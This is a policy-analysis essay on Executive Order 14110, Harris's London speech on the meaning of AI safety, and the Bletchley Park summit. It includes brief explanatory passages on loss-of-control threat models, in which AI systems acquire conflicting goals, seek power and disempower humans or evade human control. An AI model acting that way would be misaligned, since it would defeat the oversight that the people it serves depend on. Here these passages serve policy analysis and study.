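The order set stricter rules for the government's own use of AI. It gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance requiring agencies to follow minimum practices whenever their AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices were to include, where appropriate, consulting the public, checking data quality, looking for and reducing discrimination, telling people when AI was in use, monitoring systems after deployment, and offering human review and a remedy when a decision went against someone. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer.

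The order expressly drew these practices from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework, both of which had been voluntary. An agency using software to decide who gets a benefit would now have to do much of what the Blueprint had only recommended, which turned the administration's early concern with present harms into a rule for agencies. The guidance did not cover national security systems, which the order left to a separate memorandum. Biden also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, preferring limits based on specific risks.

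### Where Harris's four examples fit

In London, Harris gave four examples of harm from AI: an older man losing his health coverage, a woman threatened with deepfake images, a father wrongly imprisoned after a facial recognition error, and disinformation. Executive Order 14110 has no provision that would have directly prevented any of these harms, though it comes closer to preventing some than others.

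The order's provisions most closely match the health cover case. Section 7.2(b) gave the health department 180 days to publish a plan on how states and localities use algorithms in the public benefits it administers. The plan was meant to promote regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. It could eventually have helped someone whom a faulty algorithm had removed from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. If the man had private insurance, the closest provision was the task force's strategic plan, which covered health financing and benefits administration but imposed no immediate duty on insurers.

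Section 4.5 describes intimate deepfakes without using the word "deepfake". The order directed the government to study ways of preventing AI from producing such images, and OMB to recommend safeguards for agencies' own generative AI. Neither step would punish an abusive partner or the maker of a deepfake app, which would generally require legislation. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican critic of the order, told a hearing in March 2024 that she had introduced a bill to ensure that people who spread non-consensual pornography could not escape prosecution because AI had altered it.

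The term "facial recognition" does not appear either. Section 7.1(b) gave the Attorney General a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including police surveillance and forensic analysis, and to recommend safeguards and limits on its use. It also refers to concerns in a passage on facial recognition from a 2022 order on policing. Harris's example would fall within the report's subject, but police departments did not have to change anything.

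Disinformation is the risk that the order addresses least directly. The word appears once, in the opening list of harms, and no provision is specifically about it. The closest provisions are the labelling measures, which help people tell whether AI made an image but not whether a claim is true. The word "election" does not appear. This caution is partly due to the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech, as Chilson notes, limits what any branch of government can do about disinformation.

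### Comparing the two halves by legal force

A simple count of the order's requirements shows little imbalance between safety and present harms. The Congressional Research Service listed the requirements that call for specific products, usually by a due date. It found 27 under safety and security, 21 under innovation and competition, 4 for workers, 9 for civil rights, 9 for consumer protection, 6 for privacy, 29 for the government's use of AI and 6 for international work. Workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy together have 28, almost the same as safety. Four of the 27 safety requirements concern synthetic content, which belongs mostly with present harms, and moving them there makes the totals 32 for present harms and 23 for safety.

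*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), used a broader count and found 150 requirements. It classed 23 of them as dealing with safety standards, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another 21 concerned hiring and keeping AI specialists in government. Such counts can mislead because they give a review of job descriptions the same weight as a mandatory report on a frontier model.

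According to Stanford HAI, 90 per cent of the requirements in the safety section had a fixed deadline, compared with 64 per cent for civil rights and 50 per cent each for workers and privacy. Many of the requirements without deadlines called for continuing work. Stanford's earlier research had found that agencies verifiably carried out requirements with deadlines considerably more often than those without, so the safety section had a better chance of visible results.

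The clearest difference concerns who had to act and what they had to do. The main provisions compare as follows.

| Subject | Who had to act | Deadline | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation models | Companies, once Commerce imposed the rule | 90 days for Commerce, then continuing | Report plans, security and test results |
| Large computing clusters | Any owner or developer | 90 days for Commerce | Report location and capacity |
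| Foreign customers training large models | American cloud companies, if Commerce made the proposed rule final | 90 days for the proposal | Report customers and training runs |
| Synthetic DNA | Agencies that fund research, and their grant recipients | 180 days after the framework | Buy only from suppliers that screen |
| Police and court use of AI | Attorney General | 365 days | Report and recommend limits |
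| Algorithms in health department benefits | Health department | 180 days | Publish a plan |
| AI in the workplace | Labor Department | 180 days | Write guidance |
| AI errors in clinics | Health department | 365 days | Set up a tracking programme |
| Abusive deepfakes and labelling | Commerce | 240 days for the report | Report, then write guidance |
| Government AI affecting rights or safety | OMB, then agencies | 150 days for the guidance | Follow minimum practices |

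The new mandatory duties for private companies thus mainly concerned catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and they required companies to disclose information. The new binding rules on present harms applied to federal agencies and could change how officials treated people. Landlords, insurers and employers might receive guidance but, unlike large AI developers, would not have to send the government test results.

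The law already prohibited discrimination in housing, lending and employment, so officials could explain how existing duties applied to software. No comparable statute governed the training of very large models. The difference in approach therefore does not show that the administration cared less about discrimination. Mace, on the other side of the argument, also told the hearing that many laws, from anti-discrimination to consumer protection, already covered uses of AI.

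The president also had less control over some of the agencies involved. Independent regulators such as the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversee much of consumer protection and lending, and the order could only encourage them to act. Chilson thought this would usually work on the FTC, since the president had nominated its commissioners, but the order gave these regulators no deadline.

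Under Section 13, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and all work under the order is subject to available funds. If an agency wrongly refused someone a benefit because of an algorithm, that person could not sue on the basis of the order, although other laws might help.

Guidance can still gain force indirectly. Chilson pointed out that the FTC may accuse a company of deception if it claims to follow a standard but does not, and that courts could use NIST's tests to measure reasonable care in lawsuits over accidents. The softer provisions could therefore have affected business over time, depending on later decisions by regulators and judges.

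### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The main legal objection concerned section 4.2. Chilson argued that the Defense Production Act exists to secure materials and services for national defense, usually by putting government orders first or paying to expand capacity. He said Biden was instead using it to demand confidential information from companies that might have no government contracts. He thought the reporting rules would, if anything, discourage the production of large models. He added that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which was already considering dozens of AI bills, and that the Act was meant for emergencies and he saw no emergency.

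Republicans in Congress made the same points. In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Senator Mike Rounds said there was no national emergency on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). In the same article, the administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the Act.

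That reply is incomplete, because not every threat to national security falls under the Act. Chilson answered that the Act specifically addresses the risk that American industry cannot supply what defense needs. The order did not identify a shortage of AI, and it described AI capabilities as advancing at a "rapid speed".

The part of the Act that the administration used gave it a better argument. Biden relied on the power in Title VII to gather information, which Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has distinguished from the much stronger power in Title I to compel companies. Chilson also identified section 705, an information provision in Title VII, as the most relevant one, and acknowledged that officials commonly use it to assess the country's industrial base. Such assessments are not confined to crises, which weakens the claim that the government needed an emergency before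 it could ask questions. According to Stanford HAI's tracker, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the new rule in January 2024 as a survey requiring companies to share their safety data whenever they trained a new large language model.

Still, the critics had a stronger case here, because a survey that every qualifying company must answer for every new model, with no end date, starts to look like permanent regulation. At the March 2024 hearing (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), Mace called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal" and argued that the new powers had no logical end because AI was not going away. She also warned that a government file of sensitive AI data and computing sites would attract foreign hackers. However, she overstated the rule's scope when she described it as covering developers who were merely considering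 new AI systems. It applied to potential dual-use foundation models and very large computing clusters.

Gerald Connolly, the leading Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that the order balanced innovation with equity and would help the United States lead in ethical AI. He quoted a researcher's remark from an earlier hearing that "Brakes help you drive faster", and recalled that witnesses chosen by Republicans had praised the order while asking Congress to do more. His opening statement did not address whether the Defense Production Act authorized the order.

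The mixture of risks created a legal problem. The Mercatus Center noted that concerns about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses had driven the order, yet its testing and reporting rules relied on a national defense law. Chilson also considered discrimination, fraud and labor issues important, but as subjects for ordinary legislation rather than emergencies. Section 4.2 did cover weapons, hacking and self-replication, which are much more closely related to defense than job losses are. But the breadth that made the order attractive to civil rights groups also made it easy for opponents to question whether there was an emergency.

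Critics also complained that the order defined AI too broadly. Chilson cited Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who thought the definition would cover financial software from the 1980s. Biden had taken the definition from a law that Congress passed in 2020, though Chilson replied that the law had imposed no consequences on developers. The objection applies to the order's general guidance, which could cover many kinds of software, but much less to section 4.2, whose narrower definition and thresholds would exclude 1980s financial software.

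Chilson counted 136 deliverables in the order, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through the whole text, concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly required reports, almost all of them from within the government. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, similarly classifies the order as applying primarily to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Most of the immediate work fell on officials, but some of it could have led to rules for companies.

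Even Chilson accepted that the president could direct how the government used AI, and considered this the part of the order with the strongest legal basis. The provisions that protected people from the government's algorithms were therefore legally safer than those that required companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, though the disclosure provisions demanded more of private business.

In *White House Overreach on AI*, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, warned that presidents seldom give up such authority and that a later president with different views could use it. In 2026 Lawfare examined a dispute in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared to be threatening the AI company Anthropic with the Act's stronger Title I power. It concluded that Biden's use of the law made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at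 all, but did not make every demand lawful.

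## The London speech and its argument

Harris spoke at the US Embassy from 1:43 to 1:59 in the afternoon of 1 November, according to the White House transcript. Bilbassy-Charters (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*, put the audience at around 250 people from companies, civil society, universities and international partners. Theresa May, a former British prime minister, was among them. The title on the screen was "Artificial Intelligence: In Service of Public Interest". The summit had already opened at Bletchley Park, where the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke that day.

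Harris's office invited reporters to the speech in the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), published on 26 October, the day Sunak spoke at the Royal Society. Her staff still had six days to adjust the text, but its themes were already in place, so the speech was not an improvised answer to Sunak's. The themes were a future in which every person is safe from AI's harms and shares equally in its benefits, a role for civil society in making policy, and accountability for companies.

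### The speech in order

Harris said she would join Sunak's summit the next day but would first speak "more broadly" about the principles behind American policy. She said leaders in government, business and civil society had a duty to protect the public from AI's potential harms and to make sure everyone could enjoy its benefits. The benefits she mentioned included new medicines, higher farm output and help against climate change.

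She then turned to the dangers, which ranged from cyberattacks on a scale not seen before to biological weapons devised with AI that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these the existential threats of AI because, "of course, they could endanger the very existence ...". The transcript marks a pause here. She called the threats profound and said they demanded global action.

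Harris said that additional threats also demanded action because they were already causing harm and, "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four examples: an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father who goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and people around the world who cannot tell fact from fiction in a flood of AI-made falsehoods. After each example, she asked whether it was not existential for those affected, naming democracy in the last case. The examples resemble concerns that Harris had heard from consumer and civil rights groups in July, but this does not prove that any group supplied one.

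She concluded from these examples that the definition of AI safety had to cover "threats to humanity as a whole" as well as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable populations. She said that "we must manage all these dangers" for AI to be truly safe.

This passage takes up only about the first third of the speech. Harris went on to recall her mother, a scientist who had wanted to end breast cancer, and to describe a future in which AI advances human rights and strengthens democracies. She then reviewed the administration's work and announced new measures. She did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or a threat to humanity again.

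Harris made Executive Order 14110 sound stronger than it was. She said that AI developers would have to submit the results of safety tests to the government, without mentioning the order's thresholds. She also said that technology companies would create tools to help consumers recognize AI-generated audio and video, though the order did not require them to.

Harris was firmest about the companies, whose voluntary commitments she called a "minimum" baseline. She warned that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, communities and democracy. She wanted Congress to pass laws that would strengthen AI safety without stifling innovation, and noted that existing privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies. As she had in July, she rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.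 Six days earlier, Sunak had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Harris was therefore asking for more legislation than Sunak, her host, although she named no bill and gave no date.

### Changes from the prepared text

Reporters received excerpts from the speech about half an hour before Harris began, and Bilbassy-Charters reproduced them. The prepared definition of AI safety said that "we must consider and address" the full spectrum of risk, but Harris said, "I offer that we must". The added words made the definition sound like a proposal rather than a ruling, which was tactful for a guest redefining the subject of her host's summit. They don't support much interpretation, since speakers add such phrases out of habit and Harris kept the "must" in her next sentence. Her staff also ignored the softening in the White House's *VP Harris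 Outlines Administration's Vision for the Future of AI*, published the same day, which said that she had "defined AI safety".

Harris also added "of course" before saying that the threats could endanger humanity's existence. A listener could take this as confident agreement, or as a sign that the point was too familiar to dwell on. In the excerpts, "we must do so swiftly" followed the promise to protect the public and advance innovation together. When she spoke, Harris applied those words to passing laws, which made the call for speed more specific.

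### What the White House told reporters

The best evidence of Harris's aims for the speech is a briefing her office sent to reporters 27 minutes before it began, which reporters could attribute only to an unnamed White House official. The official gave three aims: to define AI safety and urge other countries to address the whole range of risk, to present a vision of AI in the public interest, and to offer American measures as a model for the world.

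The official said at the briefing that "many voices" in the debate thought governments and companies should have "an overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The United States agreed that these risks were profound and needed global action, but Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for action on bias, discrimination and disinformation too. She believed that "we can and must address both categories of harm".

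The speech was therefore a deliberate response to another way of framing AI risk, which the official described without naming anyone who held it. Some campaigners may well have wanted catastrophic risks to take priority over all others. But neither the extinction statement nor the British government had called for that in writing, so Harris was arguing against a stronger position than theirs.

The official also explained her question "existential to whom?". According to the briefing, catastrophic risks "are existential to humanity", while present harms "can feel existential to individuals".

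### The argument and its weak points

Harris's reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, are called existential because they could endanger humanity's existence.
2. These threats demand global action.
3. AI already causes other harms, which feel existential to the people who suffer them.
4. These harms demand action too.
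5. AI safety must therefore cover both.

Harris was already using "existential" loosely before she mentioned the health plan. In a single sentence, she went from weapons that could endanger "the lives of millions" to a danger to humanity's existence. A weapon that killed ten million people would be one of the worst crimes in history, but more than 99.8 per cent of the world's eight billion people would survive it. An existential risk need not kill everyone, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also counts a permanent totalitarian regime as one. An engineered pathogen might conceivably do permanent damage. It is harder to see how a cyberattack could, unless it set off something worse, such as a nuclear war, since people could rebuild even after a long failure of power and hospitals. However, Harris was partly reporting how other people used the word.

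Both of her examples are also cases of catastrophic misuse. She did not mention loss of control, the other main subject of the summit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out one common version of that danger in four steps, none of which requires a terrorist or criminal: some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power to achieve their goals, and humans end up disempowered as a result.

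Sunak had raised this danger in his speech, and the White House order had covered models that help to evade human control. Harris used the word "existential", which does not appear in the order, but left out this danger, which is closely associated with the word. The omission matters in practice because many defences against misuse assume that an AI system does what its user wants. Checking who orders synthetic DNA may stop a terrorist who is using a chatbot for help, but it offers much less protection against a system that pursues its own aims by other means.

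The call for global action raises a different difficulty, which is that some present harms can be dealt with locally. No country can protect itself from a pathogen alone, because pathogens cross borders. But if police in one American city arrest the wrong man because of a bad photo match, that city can change its own rules. Harris partly answered this when she said that AI developed in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere. This applies well to deepfake apps and disinformation, but poorly to an American health insurer's software. In the speech she said only that present harms "demand our action", which is easy to defend, while the official who briefed reporters said that she was urging global action on them. Britain had disputed that present harms belonged on the agenda of an international summit, and only the broader claim would show that they did.

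#### The shifting sense of "existential"

Harris used "existential" to refer to the survival of a species when she spoke of biological weapons, and to the ruin of one life when she spoke of the older man. She marked the change by saying that such harms "feel" existential, as her staff had done in the briefing, but she dropped "feel" in her questions, asking whether each harm was not existential.

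The next day, Harris (2023) went further in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, saying that the definition of an existential threat "may differ depending on who is involved". On this view, the older man's loss may be an existential threat for him, not just feel like one. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organization that studies the power of technology companies, addressed the summit that same day. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, Kak (2023) reported Harris as having said that the risks of losing health cover or being wrongly imprisoned "are existential", which is stronger than the "can feel existential" of about a day earlier.

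Democracy is a separate case because a democracy can literally cease to exist, so a threat to it can be called existential without stretching the word. Securitization theory has always allowed a state or its political order to be the referent object. It is uncertain, though, whether AI-made falsehoods could bring a democracy down. When a reporter asked about this at Bletchley Park, Harris cited Russia's interference in the 2016 election and said that AI makes false material much harder to recognize. That is a good reason to worry about public confidence in elections. But the United States went on holding elections after 2016, so the example shows damage to a democracy rather than its end.

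The obvious objection is that Harris used "existential" in two senses and relied on listeners not to notice. Someone might hear her as arguing that existential threats demand urgent action, that a cancelled health plan is an existential threat to the man who loses it, and that it therefore demands urgent action in the same way. That inference fails because existential threats are treated as exceptional on the grounds that nobody would be left to recover from them. This is not true of a cancelled health plan, however badly it hurts the man and his family.

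Harris has a good reply, which is that her conclusion does not need the word "existential". Wrongful imprisonment deserves a remedy because it is a grave injustice, whether or not anyone calls it existential. She needs only the premises that AI could cause very large disasters, that it is already hurting people, and that governments should act on both. The claim about present harms is hardly speculative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, has documented more than 1,000 instances in which AI caused or nearly caused harm.

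A similar appeal to act on both short-term and long-term risks came from the other side of the dispute. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticized a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already dangerous. The paper asked why people should not care about both, given that regulation would have to deal with both. Harris's speech is much closer to the paper than to the editorial, since she did not ask anyone to stop talking about extinction.

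The reply preserves Harris's conclusion but removes the suggestion, carried by the word "existential", that a lost health plan and a global pandemic are equally serious. Without that word, she had shown that both kinds of harm deserve some action, but not how much each deserves.

#### Should AI safety cover everything?

Philosophers have since defended a definition very similar to hers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers work on biased algorithms and privacy, as well as work on large-scale terrorism and AI agents that act autonomously. They acknowledge that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, but they consider this unfortunate.

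Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundary of a field affects who works with whom, which questions get funded, and whom politicians treat as an expert. If bias research falls outside AI safety, the people who do it are likely to be missing when governments discuss the subject. They therefore want those discussions to include researchers on both social and catastrophic harms. This is a better argument for Harris's position than the one she gave, because it does not depend on what "existential" means and it shows why the definition was worth arguing about at a summit.

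Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument supports Harris only in part, however. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and some efforts can have much more merit than others. Putting two problems in one field lets people compare them but doesn't determine the result. They are also writing about research. A university can add another line of work fairly easily, but prime ministers meeting for two days cannot discuss everything properly.

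#### "Manage all these dangers"

Harris never made such a comparison. An official could learn from "We must manage all these dangers" what to include, but not what to do first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes a spectrum from harms to individuals up to threats to civilization, but it recommends sorting risks by scope and severity "rather than treating all AI risks as equally important".

Anyone who divides a budget between preventing human extinction and preventing harm from faulty software makes a judgment about which matters more, even without writing it down. That judgment is hard because it depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Suppose that AI had a one in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which would justify a great deal of spending. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be eight lives,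 and faulty health insurance software might well be deadlier. These figures are invented, and they leave out future generations, which would make extinction count for far more. Harris gave no estimate of likelihood, and her speech would not help an official choose between a biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge and an auditor who checks benefits software for bias.

One can defend this silence, because leaders seldom rank dangers in a short speech and the two problems often fall to different departments with different budgets. About priority, the briefing implies only that catastrophic risk should not override everything else. That is compatible with giving catastrophic risk most of the money, half of it, or very little.

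### What Harris announced

The new measures partly show how the administration divided its effort. The most lasting was the United States AI Safety Institute, which the Department of Commerce was to set up inside NIST. Harris said in the speech that the institute would write rigorous standards for testing whether AI models are safe for public use. According to the White House fact sheet, it would develop guidelines and tools for evaluating dangerous capabilities and carry out evaluations, including red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking AI-generated content, transparency, privacy and harmful algorithmic discrimination.

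On paper, the institute thus matched her broad definition of safety, but descriptions of its work differed in emphasis. The Department of Commerce (2023) said that the institute would evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts", but singled out the evaluation of the most advanced models. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) reported that Raimondo, speaking at Bletchley Park, described its subject as the known and emerging risks of "frontier" models, the British term. Neither the fact sheet nor the department's release stated a budget for the institute, whereas Britain's had £100 million in funding.

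The draft rules for the government's own use of AI were the part of the package closest to Harris's examples. The Office of Management and Budget had them ready for public comment two days after Biden signed the order. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) listed uses of AI that agencies should presume to affect people's rights, including facial matching by law enforcement, systems that allocate care under public insurance, and decisions to revoke government benefits. A federal agency using AI in one of these ways would have to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions, and have officials who had not developed it review the evidence. It should not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

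The draft would require agencies to comply by 1 August 2024 or stop using the AI until they did. An agency could ask for more time, and its chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The draft did not cover national security systems, private insurers or city police forces, so it would help the wrongly imprisoned father only if a federal agency had run the search.

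The drafters did not adopt Harris's definition of safety. They separated "safety-impacting" AI, such as software that controls dams, power grids or nuclear reactors, from "rights-impacting" AI, such as facial matching and benefits decisions. A system could be both. The same core precautions applied to each group, so people could receive much of the protection Harris wanted whether or not officials called it safety.

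The only sum of money Harris mentioned in the speech was an initial commitment of $200 million from ten private foundations; the figure in the fact sheet is "more than $200 million". The ten were the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They would support work in five areas: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. Biological weapons and loss of control were not among the areas, although a project on international rules or on interpreting models could have touched on them.

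It is uncertain how much of this money was new. The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said the ten foundations "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", and its examples were of continuing work, though the foundations did promise to fund further projects and coordinate their grants. Open Philanthropy, which critics had accused of drawing Washington's attention towards speculative disasters, was not one of the ten. Judging from the lists of donors and subjects, the initiative can reasonably be seen as a counterweight to that kind of funding.

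Several smaller measures also addressed present harms. The White House planned a virtual hackathon in which teams would build AI models to detect and block fraudulent calls that use cloned voices, often to steal from older people. It asked all countries to support standards for labelling AI-generated content and verifying official material. The State Department would work with the 38 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition on a pledge about governments' own use of AI.

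The last main item concerned the military use of AI. The United States had presented a Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and Harris announced that other countries had joined it. Sources differ on how many. Harris said 30 in the speech and again the next day, while the fact sheet lists 31 by name. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, give 32, which would match the fact sheet if they counted the United States itself. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states by mid-November. China and Russia were not on the 1 November list.

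The declaration has no legal force and adds nothing to what international law already requires. The states that endorse it agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence military AI, that personnel should understand a system's limits, and that forces should test systems rigorously and try to reduce unintended bias. They also agree on safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Steene, who helped to develop the declaration, and Jenks compare this ability with the automatic self-destruct mechanisms on space rockets. Such safeguards address a modest, military version of the loss-of-control problem, which Harris had not included among her threats to humanity.

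## Bletchley Park and the reactions to the American position

### Raimondo and Harris at the summit

Gina Raimondo kept to the narrower definition of AI safety at Bletchley Park on the day Harris argued in London for a wider one. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) told delegates that they had come to address "the unique dangers of the most advanced AI". She traced those dangers to misuse and to the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". That phrase mildly describes the loss-of-control problem, which Harris left out of her speech. Raimondo did not mention bias, discrimination or disinformation in her prepared text. Her remarks alone would have suggested that the US and British governments agreed on the summit's purpose.

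Raimondo pointed to the voluntary commitments of July and the new executive order. She then announced the American AI Safety Institute, which would work with universities, companies and non-profits through a consortium and formally partner with Britain's institute. Sandle and Holton reported that she also told the audience the private sector had to "step up".

Near the end of her remarks, Raimondo compared AI with the nuclear age, when "superpowers came together to cooperate". This overstates their cooperation, since their first attempt at nuclear control had failed. Like the extinction statement, which had compared AI with nuclear war, she used the comparison to argue for joint action. But her stated aim was to prevent misuse and keep dangerous technology out of "the wrong hands", which is narrower than preventing extinction.

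Her best-known line came from the same passage. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) quoted her as saying that countries must work together on global problems but "we will compete as nations". The prepared version reads "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions". In that version, she acknowledges competition while calling for cooperation, so the line is poor evidence of hostility towards Britain.

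Harris joined the summit on 2 November. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) covered her day on behalf of other journalists. She was the last leader to arrive. A reporter shouted a question about whether the summit would make a difference, and she replied that it would. She did not answer a second question, about whether AI would "exterminate us", but politicians often ignore shouted questions. She sat to Sunak's right and did not speak while the cameras were in the room.

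The rest of her two sessions took place in private, but an unnamed White House official had sent reporters a note on what she planned to say. In the first session, with other leaders, she planned to stress the "full spectrum of AI risks", which the note listed as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and democracy. The note omitted threats to humanity as a whole, which had come first in her definition the day before. The official may have been abbreviating, but this was her own staff's summary of her message to other governments, and it kept only the half of her definition that Britain had left to other forums.

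She also planned to ask the leaders to act together to distinguish official content from AI-generated fakes, to stop lenders, medical professionals and landlords from using discriminatory algorithms, and to set up safety institutes on the American model. In the second session, which included company executives and civil society groups, she planned to tell companies to put customers, communities and democracy before profit. She would add that no conversation about AI's future should sideline workers, civil rights advocates, researchers or the communities that AI affects. The note records what she intended to say, which may differ from what she said.

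Afterwards Harris told reporters that part of the American role had been "to require that there be some understanding and appreciation" of the full spectrum of risks, according to the White House transcript. "Require" is firmer than the "I offer" of her speech, though she spoke of requiring only "some understanding". When a reporter asked whether the other leaders were now leaning towards her view, she answered that the American voice had been "significant", but did not name any leader who had changed position or any text that had changed. She then moved on to civil society, for which she said the United States had sought "an equal voice at the table".

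Harris was more specific about disinformation, calling it one of the biggest concerns of most leaders. The UK government's summaries of the second day's roundtables partly support this. Some ministers worried about AI-powered disinformation and deepfakes in coming elections, and the chair of their session recorded that the risks were already materializing. However, disinformation was part of the session's planned topic, so the ministers' interest does not show that Harris had persuaded them.

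### Who was in the room

American influence on the guest list is easier to identify. The Washington Post, in an article republished by ITPro Today, reported that Harris's office had helped get civil society leaders invited, amid fears that the list would lean towards industry. The article named three who were expected to attend: Alexandra Reeve Givens, who had been at Harris's July meeting; the AI researcher Deb Raji; and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office who had helped present the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The account relies on one unnamed source, who credited Harris's office with only part of the effort.

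"An equal voice" was an exaggeration. The summit's most practical result was an agreement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies as parties to it, but no civil society groups.

Some members of Congress had urged Harris to take the position she did. In a letter of 31 October, Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 other Democrats asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. They called global security risks "an important priority" but wanted her to raise the effect of algorithms on housing, credit, jobs, education and criminal justice. They cited *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, an article Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had published in *Science* that July, for the idea of an inclusive definition. Harris's office had announced the themes of her speech five days before the letter,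 so the letter did not prompt the speech. Representative Ted Lieu, who signed the letter, had also signed the extinction statement in May and evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### The Declaration and the roundtables

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy, and noted the risk from deceptive content. They then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The Declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The first group of concerns matches American themes, but this does not show that Americans wrote the passage, because fairness and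 human rights had been standard in international texts since the OECD's AI principles of 2019. The Declaration was also published on the day of Harris's speech, too early for the speech to have shaped it.

The first day's discussions came closer to Harris's vocabulary than the Declaration did. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes summaries of eight roundtables by their chairs. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the roundtable on AI's integration into society. She had told the Washington Post beforehand that AI was already causing problems. Her group's summary describes the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

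The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, was much less sure of a threat to humanity. According to its summary, current models pose no existential risk, and it is unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control. But there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. The group thought firmer action might be suitable in the near term, perhaps even a pause in some aspects of frontier development, which would go further than anything Harris or Sunak had proposed.

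On the day of the London speech, the summit's papers used "existential" confidently for threats to democracy and tentatively for threats to humanity. Britain published the summaries as the summit's host, not as its own policy, and a chair's summary does not bind the governments attending. The summaries still make it hard to argue that delegates at Bletchley Park discussed only threats to human survival and that only the Americans raised other risks. Britain had included the session on society in its programme by mid-October, and Markey and Jacobs praised it for doing so.

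The demonstrations that opened the first day also had a wide scope. In posts collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the UK Summit*, Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, listed their subjects as misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. After the summit, Hogarth wrote of societal harms and catastrophic risks, "We care about both." When governments and companies agreed the next day to collaborate on testing, the UK government said the tests would cover "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Britain had excluded bias and misinformation from the summit's main scope but ended up including a good deal of both.

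### How Britain replied

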